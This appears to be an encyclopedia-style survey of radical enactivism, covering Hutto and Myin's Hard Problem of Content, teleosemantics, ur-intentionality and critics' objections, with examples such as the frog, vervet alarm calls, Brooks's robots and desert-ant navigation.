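# Radical enactivism: objections to Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, and their replies

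## What radical enactivism claims and why it denies content to basic minds

Radical enactivism is a position in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Its defenders hold that most cognition, in people and other animals, consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings and involves no content, meaning nothing that could be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Daniel Hutto, of the University of Wollongong in Australia, and Erik Myin, of the University of Antwerp, developed the view together. They set it out in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), which is mostly an attack on rival views. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they answer critics and say more about their alternative. They abbreviate the view REC, for radically enactive (or embodied) cognition.

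Hutto and Myin oppose representationalism, the view that inner states that carry content explain cognition. In its classical version, which dates from the 1950s, thinking is computation over symbols that stand for things. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch broke with that view in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which launched enactivism. They proposed that perception consists in perceptually guided action, and that cognitive structures grow out of the recurring patterns of sensing and moving that allow perception to guide action. Enactivism also has a biological side, which Thompson (2018), in a review of *Evolving Enactivism*, describes as a theory of living beings as systems that generate and maintain themselves.

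*The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024) distinguishes three schools of enactivism. One continues the biological project of 1991, another concentrates on the sensorimotor patterns behind perceptual experience, and the third is Hutto and Myin's. Theirs is more a programme for removing commitments to content from existing theories of mind than a freestanding theory. They call it "radical" to contrast it with what they call conservative theories, which hold that all cognition involves content.

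### Content and basic cognition

A state has content when it represents the world as being a certain way, so that the world might turn out not to be that way. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, take this definition from the philosopher Tim Crane, who says that such a state has a "correctness condition", the condition under which it represents correctly. The definition is fairly broad, since content need not have the form of a sentence, and Hutto and Myin allow that "there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction". If content had to be sentence-like, the claim that frogs lack it would be uncontroversial.

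Someone who says "the cup is empty" makes a claim about the cup, and the claim is false if there is coffee in it. This is an example of content-involving cognition. Reaching for the cup, with the hand opening to fit the handle as the arm moves, is an example of basic cognition, Hutto and Myin's term for all cognition that does not depend on public language and shared symbols. The reach can go wrong if the fingers close too early and tip the cup over, but that does not make it false, and Hutto and Myin see no need to suppose that a description of the cup, true or false, was guiding the hand.

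When introducing *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin say that basic cognition may be complex and involve sensitivity to things quite remote in time. They find it in bacteria, plants and animals, and in much of what adult humans do.

Hutto and Myin hold two theses that differ in strength. The weaker is that cognition does not *necessarily* involve content, which would be true if even one form of cognition lacked it. The stronger is that all basic cognition lacks content. Their best-known argument does not support both theses equally.

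### The Hard Problem of Content

The Hard Problem of Content is the problem of explaining how content arises from natural ingredients without presupposing it. Hutto and Myin think that representationalists have not solved it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Content has properties such as truth and reference, and a theory of content must explain them.
2. A naturalist may start only from ingredients that science already recognises, which in practice means covariance and biological function.
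3. Covariance is not content.
4. Covariance together with a selected function is not content either.
5. So no adequate naturalistic theory of content is available.

The first premise states what we commit ourselves to when we use the word "content". For example, the statement "Antwerp is in Belgium" refers to a city, is true, and implies that the city is in Europe. Roberts (2013), reviewing *Radicalizing Enactivism*, lists the relevant features as truth, reference, accuracy and logical properties. The second premise limits what may be used to explain content. Many representationalists accept this limit because they want to account for content as part of the natural world rather than simply assume it.

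Two states of affairs covary when one varies reliably, or as a matter of law, with the other. The number of rings in a trunk covaries with the age of the tree, and smoke covaries with fire. In this sense tree rings do carry information about age, which Hutto and Myin call information-as-covariance. But the rings do not represent the tree as being eighty years old, so they cannot misrepresent its age. Hutto and Myin hold that the same is true of covariance inside an animal. A neuron that fires whenever an edge appears covaries with edges, but that alone does not make its firing a representation of edges.

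If this is right, scientists and philosophers need to be careful with their common description of organisms as picking up information from the world, then encoding and processing it, as if it were a message. Information-as-covariance is a relation between states of affairs and contains no message. An organism can be sensitive to that relation, and act successfully because of it, without extracting anything true or false. Roberts presents the result as a dilemma. Either information is only covariance, and so isn't content, or content is a further, irreducible natural property that nobody has explained. Hutto and Myin extend the point to structural similarity, like the match between a map and its terrain. Such matches are common in nature, and on their own they set no standard of correctness.

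Few philosophers would dispute the third premise. Hutto himself remarks that the point should be uncontroversial if no serious theorist ever confused covariance with content. The fourth premise needs more defense, because the leading naturalistic theories never relied on covariance alone.

Those theories belong to teleosemantics, which derives content from biological function, or from what learning or evolution selected a state to do. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and David Papineau were among the first to develop them, in the 1980s. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau explains the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm, and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Each response helps a monkey survive only in certain circumstances, and on the teleosemantic analysis those circumstances are the call's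 truth condition. So the calls, unlike tree rings, seem able to be wrong. An eagle alarm given when no eagle is near fails to do what such calls were selected to do.

Hutto and Myin agree that teleosemantics is the most promising naturalistic theory of content, but they argue that it fails. Their main example, a frog, comes from Jerry Fodor, who believed in mental representations but doubted that natural selection could determine what they mean.

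A frog flicks out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. The mechanism spread because ancestral frogs that did this got fed. The frog's inner state might represent "fly", "small dark moving thing" or "food". These are different contents because they would be correct in different circumstances. If a lead pellet flies past, a state that means "fly" is mistaken, while a state that means "small dark moving thing" is accurate. The frog's evolutionary history does not settle which content the state has. Where frogs evolved, the small dark things that moved were mostly flies, and the flies were food, so frogs would have caught just as many and left as many offspring whichever way they represented their prey. Thompson quotes Fodor's line that Darwin "cares how many flies you eat", and the description under which you eat them makes no difference to natural selection.

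Explanations by selection are extensional, meaning that they stay true whichever correct description of the prey one uses. Content, as Hutto and Myin understand it, is intensional, because it presents a thing under a particular description. Roberts quotes their claim that "biology lacks the resources" to specify the description under which a state represents its target.

In 1995 Goode and Griffiths argued that the rival descriptions of the frog's prey complement each other, so there is no need to choose between them. The frog's state would then have a composite content along the lines of "small, dark, moving, nutritious fly". Hutto and Myin reply that even a principled way of assigning content would not show that the frog needs any. Their deeper objection is that biological norms differ from norms of truth. A frog whose tongue comes back empty has failed by a biological standard, but explaining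 how frogs feed and breed does not introduce a standard of truth by which the frog got something wrong about the world.

In a passage from their 2013 book, quoted in Mann and Pain's *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2021), Hutto and Myin accept that the relevant inner states respond reliably to features of the environment, that they tend to produce certain effects, and that selection preserved them for doing both. They deny that this gives a state the function of representing that "things stand thus and so", a phrase they take from the philosopher Charles Travis. The state's function may only be to guide the animal's response.

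This second argument does not depend on the first. Even if someone showed that evolution does single out "fly", Hutto and Myin could still ask what makes the frog's state a claim about flies rather than just a means of catching them.

### How much the argument is meant to prove

The conclusion is more modest than the tone of the books suggests. When the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini criticised the first book in a blog post, *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, Hutto replied in the comments that he and Myin "don't even try to provide a knock-down argument against representationalism". The argument from the Hard Problem is conditional. If nobody currently has a developed theory of content, representationalists have no argument that their explanations are ultimately superior to enactivist ones, and cannot use the supposed need for content to rule enactivism out.

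Hutto even lists ways a representationalist might carry on. One is to treat representation as a primitive posit justified by the success of cognitive science, an approach he associates with Tyler Burge. Another is to treat talk of content as a useful fiction, though he doubts this will work in the end. He also concedes to Cameron Buckner, who defended Dretske in the same discussion, that there may be a way to rescue the teleosemantic account. If so, Hutto says, he and Myin would be wrong about what cognition involves.

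So the Hard Problem supports the weaker thesis, that cognition without content is a serious possibility, much better than it supports the claim that basic minds have no content. Hutto makes the larger prediction that content will turn out to play a far smaller role in explaining cognition than most researchers now assume, and he calls this a "strong bet". To win it, he and Myin must show that explanations without content work, and they start from cases such as the simple robots that Rodney Brooks built in the 1980s.

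### Directedness without content

Hutto and Myin reject teleosemantics as a theory of content but keep most of its biology. Their revised version, which they call teleosemiotics, uses evolutionary function to explain what an organism is directed at, without attributing content to the organism. Thompson traces the idea, which predates the name, to a 2006 paper by Peter Godfrey-Smith.

Past frogs succeeded because they responded to certain things in their environment, and on the revised theory this history determines what present-day frogs target. The target is at once a fly, a small dark moving thing and food, and there is no need to choose among these descriptions because the frog does not describe it as anything. This indeterminacy, which defeated the theory of content, is therefore not a problem for a theory of targeting.

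Hutto and Myin call this directedness ur-intentionality, from the German prefix meaning original or primitive. "Intentionality" is a philosophical term, associated with Franz Brentano, for the way mental states are directed at things. Hutto and Myin think an organism can be directed at something without representing it as being some way. Many philosophers have assumed otherwise, and in Hutto and Myin's view this assumption conflates two strands in Brentano's formulation. They also hold that a creature without content need not be a stimulus-response machine, since living agents can adapt to circumstances without representing anything.

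Hutto and Myin accept that content exists, since people make claims that are true or false, so they must explain where it comes from. An account that appeals to social practices risks circularity. Taking part in a practice requires cognition. If cognition requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content, then the practices presuppose the content they were meant to explain. Hutto and Myin try to avoid the circle by denying that intentionality requires content. Creatures with only ur-intentionality, which is directedness without content, could then take part in social practices. *The natural origins of content* (Hutto and Satne, 2015) develops this strategy by assigning different parts of the explanation to theories that usually compete. Teleosemantics, without its semantic claims, explains ur-intentionality, and the neo-pragmatist tradition, which derives content from social norms,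 explains how content develops later.

The account has two steps. In the first, creatures target one another, and one another's attitudes, without representing them. They can imitate, follow and regulate what others attend to, which is enough for basic forms of social learning. In the second, content appears when a community develops public symbols and, above all, practices of making claims. To take part in these practices, a speaker must not only respond to things but represent them as being a certain way, independently of what anyone might say about them. Claims are then held to a standard that did not apply to the frog, because a claim can serve the speaker's purposes and still be false, and others in the practice can say so. This sequence has to occur both in the history of the species and in each child who masters the practices.

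Older capacities remain when this happens. On Hutto and Myin's account of memory, for instance, basic remembering is a kind of simulation with no correctness conditions. Once people can tell stories about their lives, the same capacity can support claims about what happened to them and when.

For this part of the project, Hutto and Myin go beyond the covariance and function of the second premise and draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience. They defend this as "relaxed naturalism", which does not require philosophy to reduce everything to one narrow set of scientific terms. They say the Hard Problem is impossibly hard only for naturalists who restrict themselves to overly narrow resources. Critics doubt that the wider resources can explain how social learning leads to language without assuming content, and Hutto and Myin themselves present their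 account so far as a sketch.

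## Has the Hard Problem of Content been solved?

Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, argues that philosophers had solved the problem decades before Hutto and Myin named it. He agrees with them that covariance is not content, because covariance is symmetrical and representation need not be. If smoke varies with fire, fire varies with smoke, but a portrait represents its sitter and not vice versa. However, he thinks Hutto and Myin attack a position almost nobody holds, since only the crudest causal theory of reference, which Fodor half-jokingly attributed to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, treats covariance alone as enough for content. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, likewise finds that both sides accept the point about covariance but disagree about what follows from it.

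### Covariance with a function added

The serious theories add something to covariance. Fodor adds facts about what would happen in other circumstances, while Millikan and Dretske add function. Miłkowski relies most on a formula that Dretske published in 1986 for what he called functional meaning. Slightly reworded, it runs:

d's being G functionally means that w is F when

d has the function of indicating the condition of w, and one way it does this is by being G, which indicates that w is F.

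In the case of a fuel gauge, d is the gauge, w is the tank, G is the needle's resting on zero, and F is the tank's being empty. "Indicates" means strict covariance, so in a working gauge the needle rests on zero only when the tank is empty. Clause (a) specifies the gauge's function. Clause (b) links one state of the gauge to one state of the tank, and the needle's other positions get their meanings in the same way.

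Indication on its own cannot be false. If the needle sticks at zero while the tank is full, it no longer indicates that the tank is empty, because the covariance has broken down. But the gauge still has its function, so on Dretske's account the stuck needle still means, falsely, that the tank is empty. Miłkowski concludes that covariance and function together supply truth conditions without adding anything non-natural. He admits that the account has faults, including Dretske's imprecise early notion of function and his failure to connect content with the control of action. Miłkowski claims only that the formula solves the problem in principle.

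A fuel gauge gets its function from engineers, who already have minds, so Dretske needed functions that arise without a designer. In the comments on *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Cameron Buckner defends Dretske by appealing to functions that come from learning. As Buckner reads Dretske, a state has content when learning selects it to control behaviour because of what it covaries with. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain covaries with the light, and through reward it comes to trigger the pressing. It gets this role because it covaries with the light, and from then on its function is to indicate the light. Buckner thinks this account needs nothing beyond elementary learning theory.

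He also thinks Dretske can escape much of the ambiguity in the frog's case, because Dretske's informational relations rest on laws rather than on which things happened to occur together in the past. So if small dark things and flies can occur without each other, there is a fact about which of them the frog's state would track.

Hutto was not persuaded. Dretske writes that an indicator indicates *that* something is so, and "that" normally introduces a proposition, as it does in "she said that the tank is empty". If indication is only covariance, there is no proposition for "that" to introduce, and Hutto suspects Dretske of assuming one without accounting for it. Without that assumption, content has to come entirely from selection, and Hutto and Myin have already argued that covariance plus selection gives a state a function but no content. Miłkowski is, if anything, more exposed to this complaint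 than Dretske, since he calls indication a basic form of predication. Predication ascribes a property to a thing, and tree rings don't ascribe any property to a tree.

Hutto added a difficulty about nested information, which he had raised in a 1999 book. Every square is a rectangle, so a signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and it is unclear which of these a state has the function of indicating. Buckner answered with Dretske's view that a signal carries only its most specific information in "digital" form, here that the thing is square, and that this is the content. This rule doesn't settle the content when each piece of information is nested in the other. In W. V. Quine's example, wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. Dretske accepts that a simple concept, one without parts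 of its own, cannot distinguish the two, and Buckner knows of no psychologist who ever needed it to. The thread ends with Buckner asking Hutto what was wrong with this.

Buckner seems to have the stronger argument about nesting, but the formula leaves open whether the step from function to truth is justified. Dretske defines functional meaning so that a state that fails at its job of indicating is false. Yet a heart that stops pumping also fails at its job without being false. Dretske's definition solves the problem for anyone who accepts it, but Hutto and Myin in effect reject it with their fourth premise.

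Neumann (2023), in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*, offers a shorter solution, "an easy solve". He argues that the brain sorts its input into categories, and that to sort something into a category is to represent it *as* something. An example that Salis takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom counts against this argument. A piece of iron also sorts its surroundings, by rusting in some and not in others, without representing them. So sorting needs some further feature to count as representation, and the Hard Problem is to explain what that feature is.

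### Content as a property of a whole system

In *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Mohan Matthen accepts that content has properties such as truth and implication, and that covariance alone does not provide them. Hutto and Myin infer from this that representationalists need a kind of information "meatier than covariance", but Matthen thinks the inference is invalid.

In Matthen's example, Sally believes that it is raining, and that if it is raining, the match is off. Suppose that each belief covaries reliably with the corresponding fact. We expect Sally to conclude that the match is off, but the two covariances do not guarantee that she will, because each belief could track its own fact without interacting with the other. She draws the conclusion because human beliefs affect one another in ways that fit what they are about. On Matthen's view, a state has content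 because of how the whole system treats it, and the information it carries can still be plain covariance. He thinks vision works in the same way. Some cells respond to circles, lines and ovals, and a brain area that specialises in faces becomes active only when these shapes line up as a face.

If this is right, the second premise of Hutto and Myin's argument leaves out something naturalists can use to explain content. The way a system's states interact is as natural as covariance or function, so a naturalist may appeal to it too.

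In the comments on *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Hutto mentioned the review as one of several negative assessments that made him want to restate the book's logic, but he did not discuss Sally. Myin came closer to a reply in the same thread. He had in mind the idea that a mechanism has content because its workings parallel some other domain, as a calculator's states parallel sums. He wrote that the parallel already explains how the mechanism functions, and that "a contentless isomorphism will do all the work" with fewer theoretical commitments.

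Matthen's account may also be circular. He says that the system respects the logic of the information its states carry, but covariance has no logic. "It is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" imply something only if they are already propositions. Matthen could answer that states can be described as propositional because of how they interact, even if they had no content beforehand. The face area fits this answer better than Sally does, because we can describe what its cells respond to without attributing beliefs to them. But it is less obvious that anything in the face area is true or false.

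### Using content without a theory of it

Miłkowski thinks that cognitive scientists may use the notion of content without having a philosophical theory of it, just as experimenters may measure things without having a philosophical theory of measurement. He grants that someone who is trying to explain content must not presuppose it. But a psychologist who uses content to explain something else, such as how people recognise faces, may assume that some naturalistic account of content exists without being able to give it.

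Hutto concedes nearly all of this. In the comments on *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, he asks whether representationalism requires a naturalised theory of content and answers "Not at all". But he thinks the cognitive sciences are still developing, so their successes so far are weak evidence about which explanations will win. Piccinini reads the record differently. He says that Quine's attempt to rid science of intentionality and the philosopher Stephen Stich's later attempt to rid cognitive science of representation both failed because the notion was too useful. On either view, the Hard Problem gives psychologists no reason to stop appealing to representations.

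Piccinini also doubts that there is much to argue about. As he understands them, Hutto and Myin refuse to call anything a representation unless it has the reference, truth and inferential relations found in language. Cognitive scientists require less than that when they use the word. He asks whether Hutto and Myin, if they dislike this usage, would object to "schmepresentations" instead.

Hutto replies that he and Myin chose to argue about content because "representation" has no settled meaning, and policing the word would be hopeless. He distinguishes three views of what teleosemantics delivers: full truth-conditional content, some weaker kind of content, or no correctness conditions at all but only a special involvement between organism and environment. He and Myin hold the third view, and he thinks the choice among the three is not merely verbal. Mark Rowlands made a similar charge in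 2017, arguing that it makes no practical or theoretical difference whether the cognitive sciences need a representational theory of mind. Hutto and Myin answer in *Much ado about nothing?* that the question affects both how we conceive of minds and which theoretical framework the sciences of mind should adopt.

This is a good defence against a representationalist who says that the frog's state is true or false, but a weaker one against a representationalist who says only that the state has the function of tracking flies, and calls that a representation. Hutto and Myin say much the same about the frog in their own account, which they call teleosemiotics. Hutto grants that once content is dropped, a dispute over whether to keep the word "representation" would be more or less purely semantic.

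### A double standard for language?

Hutto and Myin accept that language has content. Piccinini calls this the most baffling aspect of their book, because an argument that rules out every naturalistic account of content also rules out any such account of linguistic content. He thinks an argument that proves so much must contain a mistake.

Miłkowski turns the point into a dilemma, crediting M. I. Harvey with noticing the double standard. We have no complete theory of truth for any natural language. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formalised languages and insisted that his definition did not carry over to languages like English. We can, however, state the truth conditions of simple sentences one at a time. Miłkowski thinks the science of vision likewise has only partial accounts of when a perceptual state is accurate. He concludes that Hutto and Myin should accept content in both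 language and perception or reject it in both. Rejecting it in both is semantic nihilism, the view that nothing is ever true or false. Nobody can coherently argue for that, because to argue for a view is to put it forward as true.

Some enactivists want to drop content altogether. In *REC*, Myin and Hutto (2015) reply both to critics who find their position too radical and to those who find it not radical enough, and call it "just radical enough".

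The two halves of Miłkowski's dilemma are not quite parallel. By his own argument, anyone who joins the debate must grant that statements can be true or false, but nothing similar forces us to grant that states in the visual system can be. Hutto and Myin can therefore accept content in language before they have a theory of it, and still ask for evidence of content elsewhere.

To explain what makes language different, Myin and Jasper van den Herik, who had earlier argued for an enactivism with no content at all, distinguish being *specific* to something from *specifying* it. When rain wets the soil in Hatfield, the wet soil is specific to the rain, but it does not specify that it is raining, as the sentence "it is raining in Hatfield" does. On their account, specifying depends on truth-telling practices, in which people can ask whether a remark is true or how to use a word. For example, parents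 correct a child who says that the cat is on the mat when the cat is beside it. The correction concerns how things are, even if nobody has a practical need to find the cat.

Content then belongs to an activity in its setting, not to an inner state or even a mark on paper. A designer who absent-mindedly doodles a chair makes no claim about chairs, but if someone asks her what the Eames lounge chair looks like and she draws a Rietveld chair, she has made a mistake.

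This answers the charge of inconsistency. But since Hutto and Myin draw on anthropology and developmental psychology to explain language, they can hardly limit representationalists to the short list of resources in their second premise. Matthen can then appeal to the organisation of systems, and Miłkowski to what he calls control information, the difference that a signal makes to what its receiver is ready to do. The lamp on a stereo, for example, has only two states but can affect many of its owner's later choices. Hutto and Myin can still ask how such things produce truth, but they can no longer say in advance that naturalists lack the resources to explain content.

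### One mind or two?

If content arises in social practices, adults engage in both basic and content-involving cognition. In a 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism*, Martin Weichold asked how the two work together. When a woman walks to the theatre, her body's adjustments to pavements and kerbs look like basic cognition, but her intention to go there has content. The interface problem is to explain how cognition with content can influence cognition without it, as it must if her intention guides her legs.

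Myin and Van den Herik reply that she has only one mind, and that "basic" and "content-involving" describe activities, not parts of her. They compare her case to arithmetic. When someone writes "5" in answer to "3 + 2", writing the figure is giving the answer, and they can do it because long training reshaped their ability to make marks. They do not work out the sum in one mind and then send instructions to another that moves the hand. Similarly, her walk to the theatre is intentional because of what surrounds it, which might include buying a ticket or asking a friend to come along, and none of this has to be an inner item that steers her legs.

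This is a plausible account of how people acquire such skills, but it is less convincing about what happens during the walk. Suppose she remembers halfway that the show is tomorrow and turns back. Her remembering, not the ticket, explains why she turned at that corner. Myin and Van den Herik would call the remembering an activity, and they accept that activities with content can explain what people do. But they still need to explain how the remembering changes the course of her walk.

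### The kink

Hutto and Myin describe the development from basic to content-involving cognition as "kinky", like a line that changes direction without a gap. In their view, evolution and social learning led to content without any inexplicable leap, but minds with content differ in kind from minds without it.

Moyal-Sharrock (2019), in *From Deed to Word*, objects to this from within enactivism. Following Wittgenstein, she sees language as an extension of action. She sees no reason to call it different in kind if other species could in principle have developed the same practices but did not. She also thinks that other animals already have some content. Small male fall field crickets produce courtship calls that signal the body size of males in better condition, which looks like false representation. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are arbitrary symbols, like words, since the bark that warns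 of a leopard does not resemble one. The linguist James Hurford, whom she quotes, counts up to about thirty distinct calls among wild chimpanzees and tens of thousands of words in a human language, and regards this vast difference as one of degree.

Myin and Van den Herik answer that she conflates being meaningful with having content. Suppose a vervet gives the snake call at the sight of a garden hose. We can describe the call as incorrect, but this does not help explain what the monkey does, because vervets have no way of considering whether a call was true. Their calls succeed if the monkeys avoid being eaten. On continuity, Myin and Van den Herik point out that builders can use the same stone for a house or a cathedral, and a cathedral allows activities that a house does not. They cite as evidence of a real discontinuity that only humans accumulate and refine knowledge over generations.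 They claim only that no other animals are known to have truth-telling practices, not that none could ever develop them.

*Keeping cognition kinky*, another reply to Moyal-Sharrock, defends two claims. The first is that creatures capable of full-fledged contentful thought differ from others in qualitatively important ways. Moyal-Sharrock could accept most of that and still dislike the phrase "in kind". The second, more contentious claim is that the origin of content needs a special explanation, and can't be explained simply by earlier abilities becoming more elaborate.

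Hutto and Myin's answer about vervets leaves their view somewhat more open to objection, because it adds a requirement for content. In their first book, they found content wherever there were conditions of satisfaction. They now also require that a creature belong to a practice in which it can ask whether those conditions hold. A representationalist will say that this confuses being wrong with being able to notice that one is wrong. Piccinini's complaint that they judge all content by the standard of language also fits this version better than the original.

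### Could truth-telling begin without content?

If content depends on a practice of evaluating claims, the practice must have started among creatures that did not yet make claims. In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) asks how any physical system first comes to have states that represent things. Wu argues that the major theories of mind do not explain this because, at some step, each describes a system that is already organised to represent. Wu includes enactivism among these theories, and writes that Hutto and Myin themselves call the transition to content-involving cognition the Hard Problem of Content.

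In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin use the name differently, for a problem that arises for those who hold that basic cognition involves content. In a later post, they count avoiding this problem as an advantage of going without content. They still have to explain how content began, and Wu sets two reasonable conditions for that explanation. It must describe the creatures at the start without presupposing that they have content, and it must make the change to having content intelligible.

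Hutto and Myin can meet the first condition if ur-intentionality is what they say it is. For example, creatures could stop responding to a companion whose alarms usually aren't followed by danger, without thinking that the companion has said something false.

The second condition is harder to meet. Myin and Van den Herik make content depend on the ability to talk about talk, but someone who asks "is that true?" is asking about something that can already be true. They adapt the idea from Fodor, who avoided this difficulty because he believed that thoughts have content whether or not people reflect on them. Donald Davidson's work does not solve the problem either. Hutto and Satne (2018) explain in *Demystifying Davidson* that Davidson held that propositional thought depends on the practice of interpreting others. But the interpreter he imagines, who has only observations to go on, can already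 think in propositions.

Perhaps claims and the evaluation of claims developed together. Suppose a group has a call for leopards, and its members cuff anyone who calls when there is no leopard. At first they do this because they miss a meal when they flee needlessly. Later they do it even when the false call helped them, say by scaring rivals away from a fruit tree. Their response now depends on whether there was a leopard, regardless of whether the call helped them. That is close to a norm of truth, and it could have developed without anyone representing anything.

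The call would still not be a claim. Salis, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, describes a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot labels things correctly, but it does not grasp what follows from its words, so it has not judged that anything is red. To make claims, the callers would need to connect their calls so that one could count as a reason for or against another.

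This sequence is not obviously circular, but it includes stages at which it is hard to say whether a call has content, and Hutto and Myin admit that their account leaves out many details. Filling in more of these stages makes the transition more intelligible, but also brings them closer to Moyal-Sharrock's view that it was gradual. Representationalists are not much better placed. Wu makes the same complaint about teleosemantics, on which a state gets its content from its function only if the organism already has mechanisms that use the state as a guide. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that those mechanisms evolved gradually, as Hutto and Myin would say of language.

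## Does explaining cognition require content?

Even if Hutto and Myin are right that nobody has explained how content arises, representationalists could still have good reason to believe in it if the best explanations of what animals and people do depend on it. So Hutto and Myin need examples of intelligent behaviour that we can explain without content, and they rely most on the example of a robot.

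### Brooks's robots

Matthen's *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* describes a robot, built by Rodney Brooks, that wandered around avoiding obstacles without building an internal map of its surroundings, as robots traditionally had. Once a second, its sonar sent the distance and direction of nearby objects to two processes at the same time. One halted the robot if anything was directly ahead. The other treated objects as if they pushed the robot away with a force inversely proportional to the square of their distance. Brooks denied that any of the robot's internal signals had a meaning. He wrote that the most one could say was that "one number is passed from a process to another".

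In the comments on *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Hutto calls such robots an "existence proof" of cognition without content. This works only if the robots are engaged in cognition and content plays no part in explaining what they do. Hutto accepts that if even these robots need content, radical enactivism is false "across the board". A commenter named Ken asks why anyone should grant that the robots have cognition at all. Piccinini thinks Hutto and Myin are relying on intuition there, but he is willing to grant the point because he thinks nothing follows from it about sophisticated cognition. Many animals hide food in thousands of places and find it again, and according to Piccinini the only explanation we have of such abilities involves representations.

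Hutto replies that the robots show only that contentless cognition is possible, and that further research has to settle how far it extends. He and Myin suggest that similar principles may explain much of what people do with their hands, but their 2013 book leaves the detailed explanations to others. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad logic, but it doesn't explain how animals find their hidden food.

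Matthen disputes even the existence proof. He says the robot senses things *as* having a location, and that we could not understand why a routine is in its code without knowing that the routine helps the robot avoid obstacles. The point about the code seems right, but it shows only that the routine has a function, and Hutto and Myin accept talk of functions.

In 1994, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already raised the problem of scope in a sharper form. They granted that Brooks's robots do without representations, but pointed out that these robots respond only to things they can sense at the time. Animals also deal with things that are absent. For example, a macaque that has seen another macaque grooming a high-ranking female avoids fighting the groomer, even long after the grooming has stopped, because the female may come to the groomer's aid.

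Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, a recent paper from Myin's university, answers that this challenge assumes an environment with too few cues to guide behaviour. He imagines Benedetta, who lands at an airport 60 km from Milan on her first visit and wants to see the cathedral. She can't perceive it, and she has had no chance to form a mental map of the city. She gets there by following signs, checking her phone and counting metro stops. So the cathedral's absence does not by itself show that she needs an inner stand-in for it. Facchin concludes that the challenge gives us no reason to posit representations in her head, though he does not claim that there are none.

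The example is awkward for radical enactivists, though, because signs and metro maps are public symbols. Hutto and Myin accept that such symbols have content, and macaques have nothing like them.

### Learning and finding the way home

Brooks's robot stored nothing about its surroundings, and Matthen thinks this makes it a poor guide to animals, which learn. Even the sea hare, a marine invertebrate with about 20,000 neurons, can learn to withdraw its gill in response to a new stimulus. Matthen calls the lasting change in its nervous system "a stored representation of an environmental regularity".

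Matthen concedes that this change might affect only a single response. His better example is a dog that has learned to expect its food at five. If the food doesn't come, the dog sits by its bowl, whines, pesters its owner and slobbers. One piece of learning controls all of these behaviours, and the situation determines which ones the dog produces. He infers that the dog has a discrete inner representation, since learning could hardly have rewired each behaviour separately.

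Hutto and Myin explain such behaviour by an animal's history of interactions. Walmsley (2017), in *Please Explain*, thinks this is the wrong kind of explanation. He borrows a case from Jan Degenaar and Myin, in which someone has walked around a sideboard in her hallway for years and keeps taking the same curve after the sideboard is gone. Her history explains why she has the habit, but we also want to know what in her produces the curve today. If the answer is a learned link between a stimulus and a response, Walmsley objects that such links can't explain all behaviour.

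Walmsley cites an experiment that Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan published in 1981. Desert ants walked from their nest to a feeder 20 metres away. The experimenters then moved them to a test area several hundred metres away, which had a replica of the feeder. From there the ants walked straight to where the nest would have been if nobody had moved them, and began to search. They could not have been following landmarks, which would have led them to the real nest, or acting out of habit, because they had never made this journey before. He concludes that the ants used representations to compute their position from the distances and directions they had walked.

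The computation is simple. An ant that has gone 12 metres east and 16 metres north is 20 metres from home in a straight line, because 12² + 16² = 20². To get back, it needs an inner state that changes with every step and later guides its return, so its present surroundings are not enough to explain its route. But it doesn't follow that the state represents where the nest is. Kuokkanen and Rusanen, in *Making too many enemies*, point out that on some theories a physical system can compute without its states having any meaning. They think Hutto and Myin were wrong to reject computation along with content, and that computation is compatible with contentless directedness.

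If Hutto and Myin accepted this offer, they could explain the ants and probably the dog. They would say that the dog has a single lasting state that has many effects and is directed at its dinner without describing it. But basic cognition would then depend on stored inner states and operations on them, much as cognitive scientists have long supposed, and would be much less like Brooks's robot.

### Combining sight and touch

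Matthen also argues that parts of the brain must exchange messages that have content. He cites Marc Ernst and Martin Banks, who argued in 2002 that when sight and touch disagree, say about an object's shape, the percept from each sense depends on both. The brain gives more weight to the sense that seems more reliable, so when vision degrades, touch counts for more. Matthen thinks this requires "meta-content", or content about how far to trust other content.

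Suppose, for example, that a block looks 50 mm wide and feels 56 mm wide. If sight gets twice the weight of touch, the combined estimate is (2 × 50 + 1 × 56) / 3 = 52 mm. If fog makes sight less reliable than touch and the weights swap, the estimate becomes 54 mm.

A pair of springs can produce the same weighted average. If one spring pulls a pointer towards 50 and another, half as stiff, pulls it towards 56, the pointer comes to rest at 52. Neither spring represents its own reliability or the other's. So the averaging can happen without content, provided that something reduces the influence of the visual signal when vision gets worse. Noise in the signal might do this directly, or learning might have tuned the system to do it.

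But the springs do not explain why the brain weights its signals this way. To explain that, we must say that the weighting brings the estimate closer to the block's actual width, and this is what Matthen wants to call content. Hutto and Myin can reply that selection or learning favoured the arrangement because it helped the animal deal with its surroundings. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and the experiment does not help us choose between them.

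### What scientists mean by "representation"

Matteo Colombo argued for neural representations from a more sophisticated case, people's compliance with social norms. He held that positing such representations explains central cases of compliance in a way that nothing else does. Hutto and Myin (2014), in *Neural representations not needed*, replied that he had shown at most that such representations are possible. They accused him of confusing claims about what cognition consists in with claims about what explains it. They also argued that representationalists who weaken the notion of content to avoid the Hard Problem end up with neural representations that are either unable to fill their intended role or representations in name only. Colombo answered by clarifying which kind of neural representationalism he meant.

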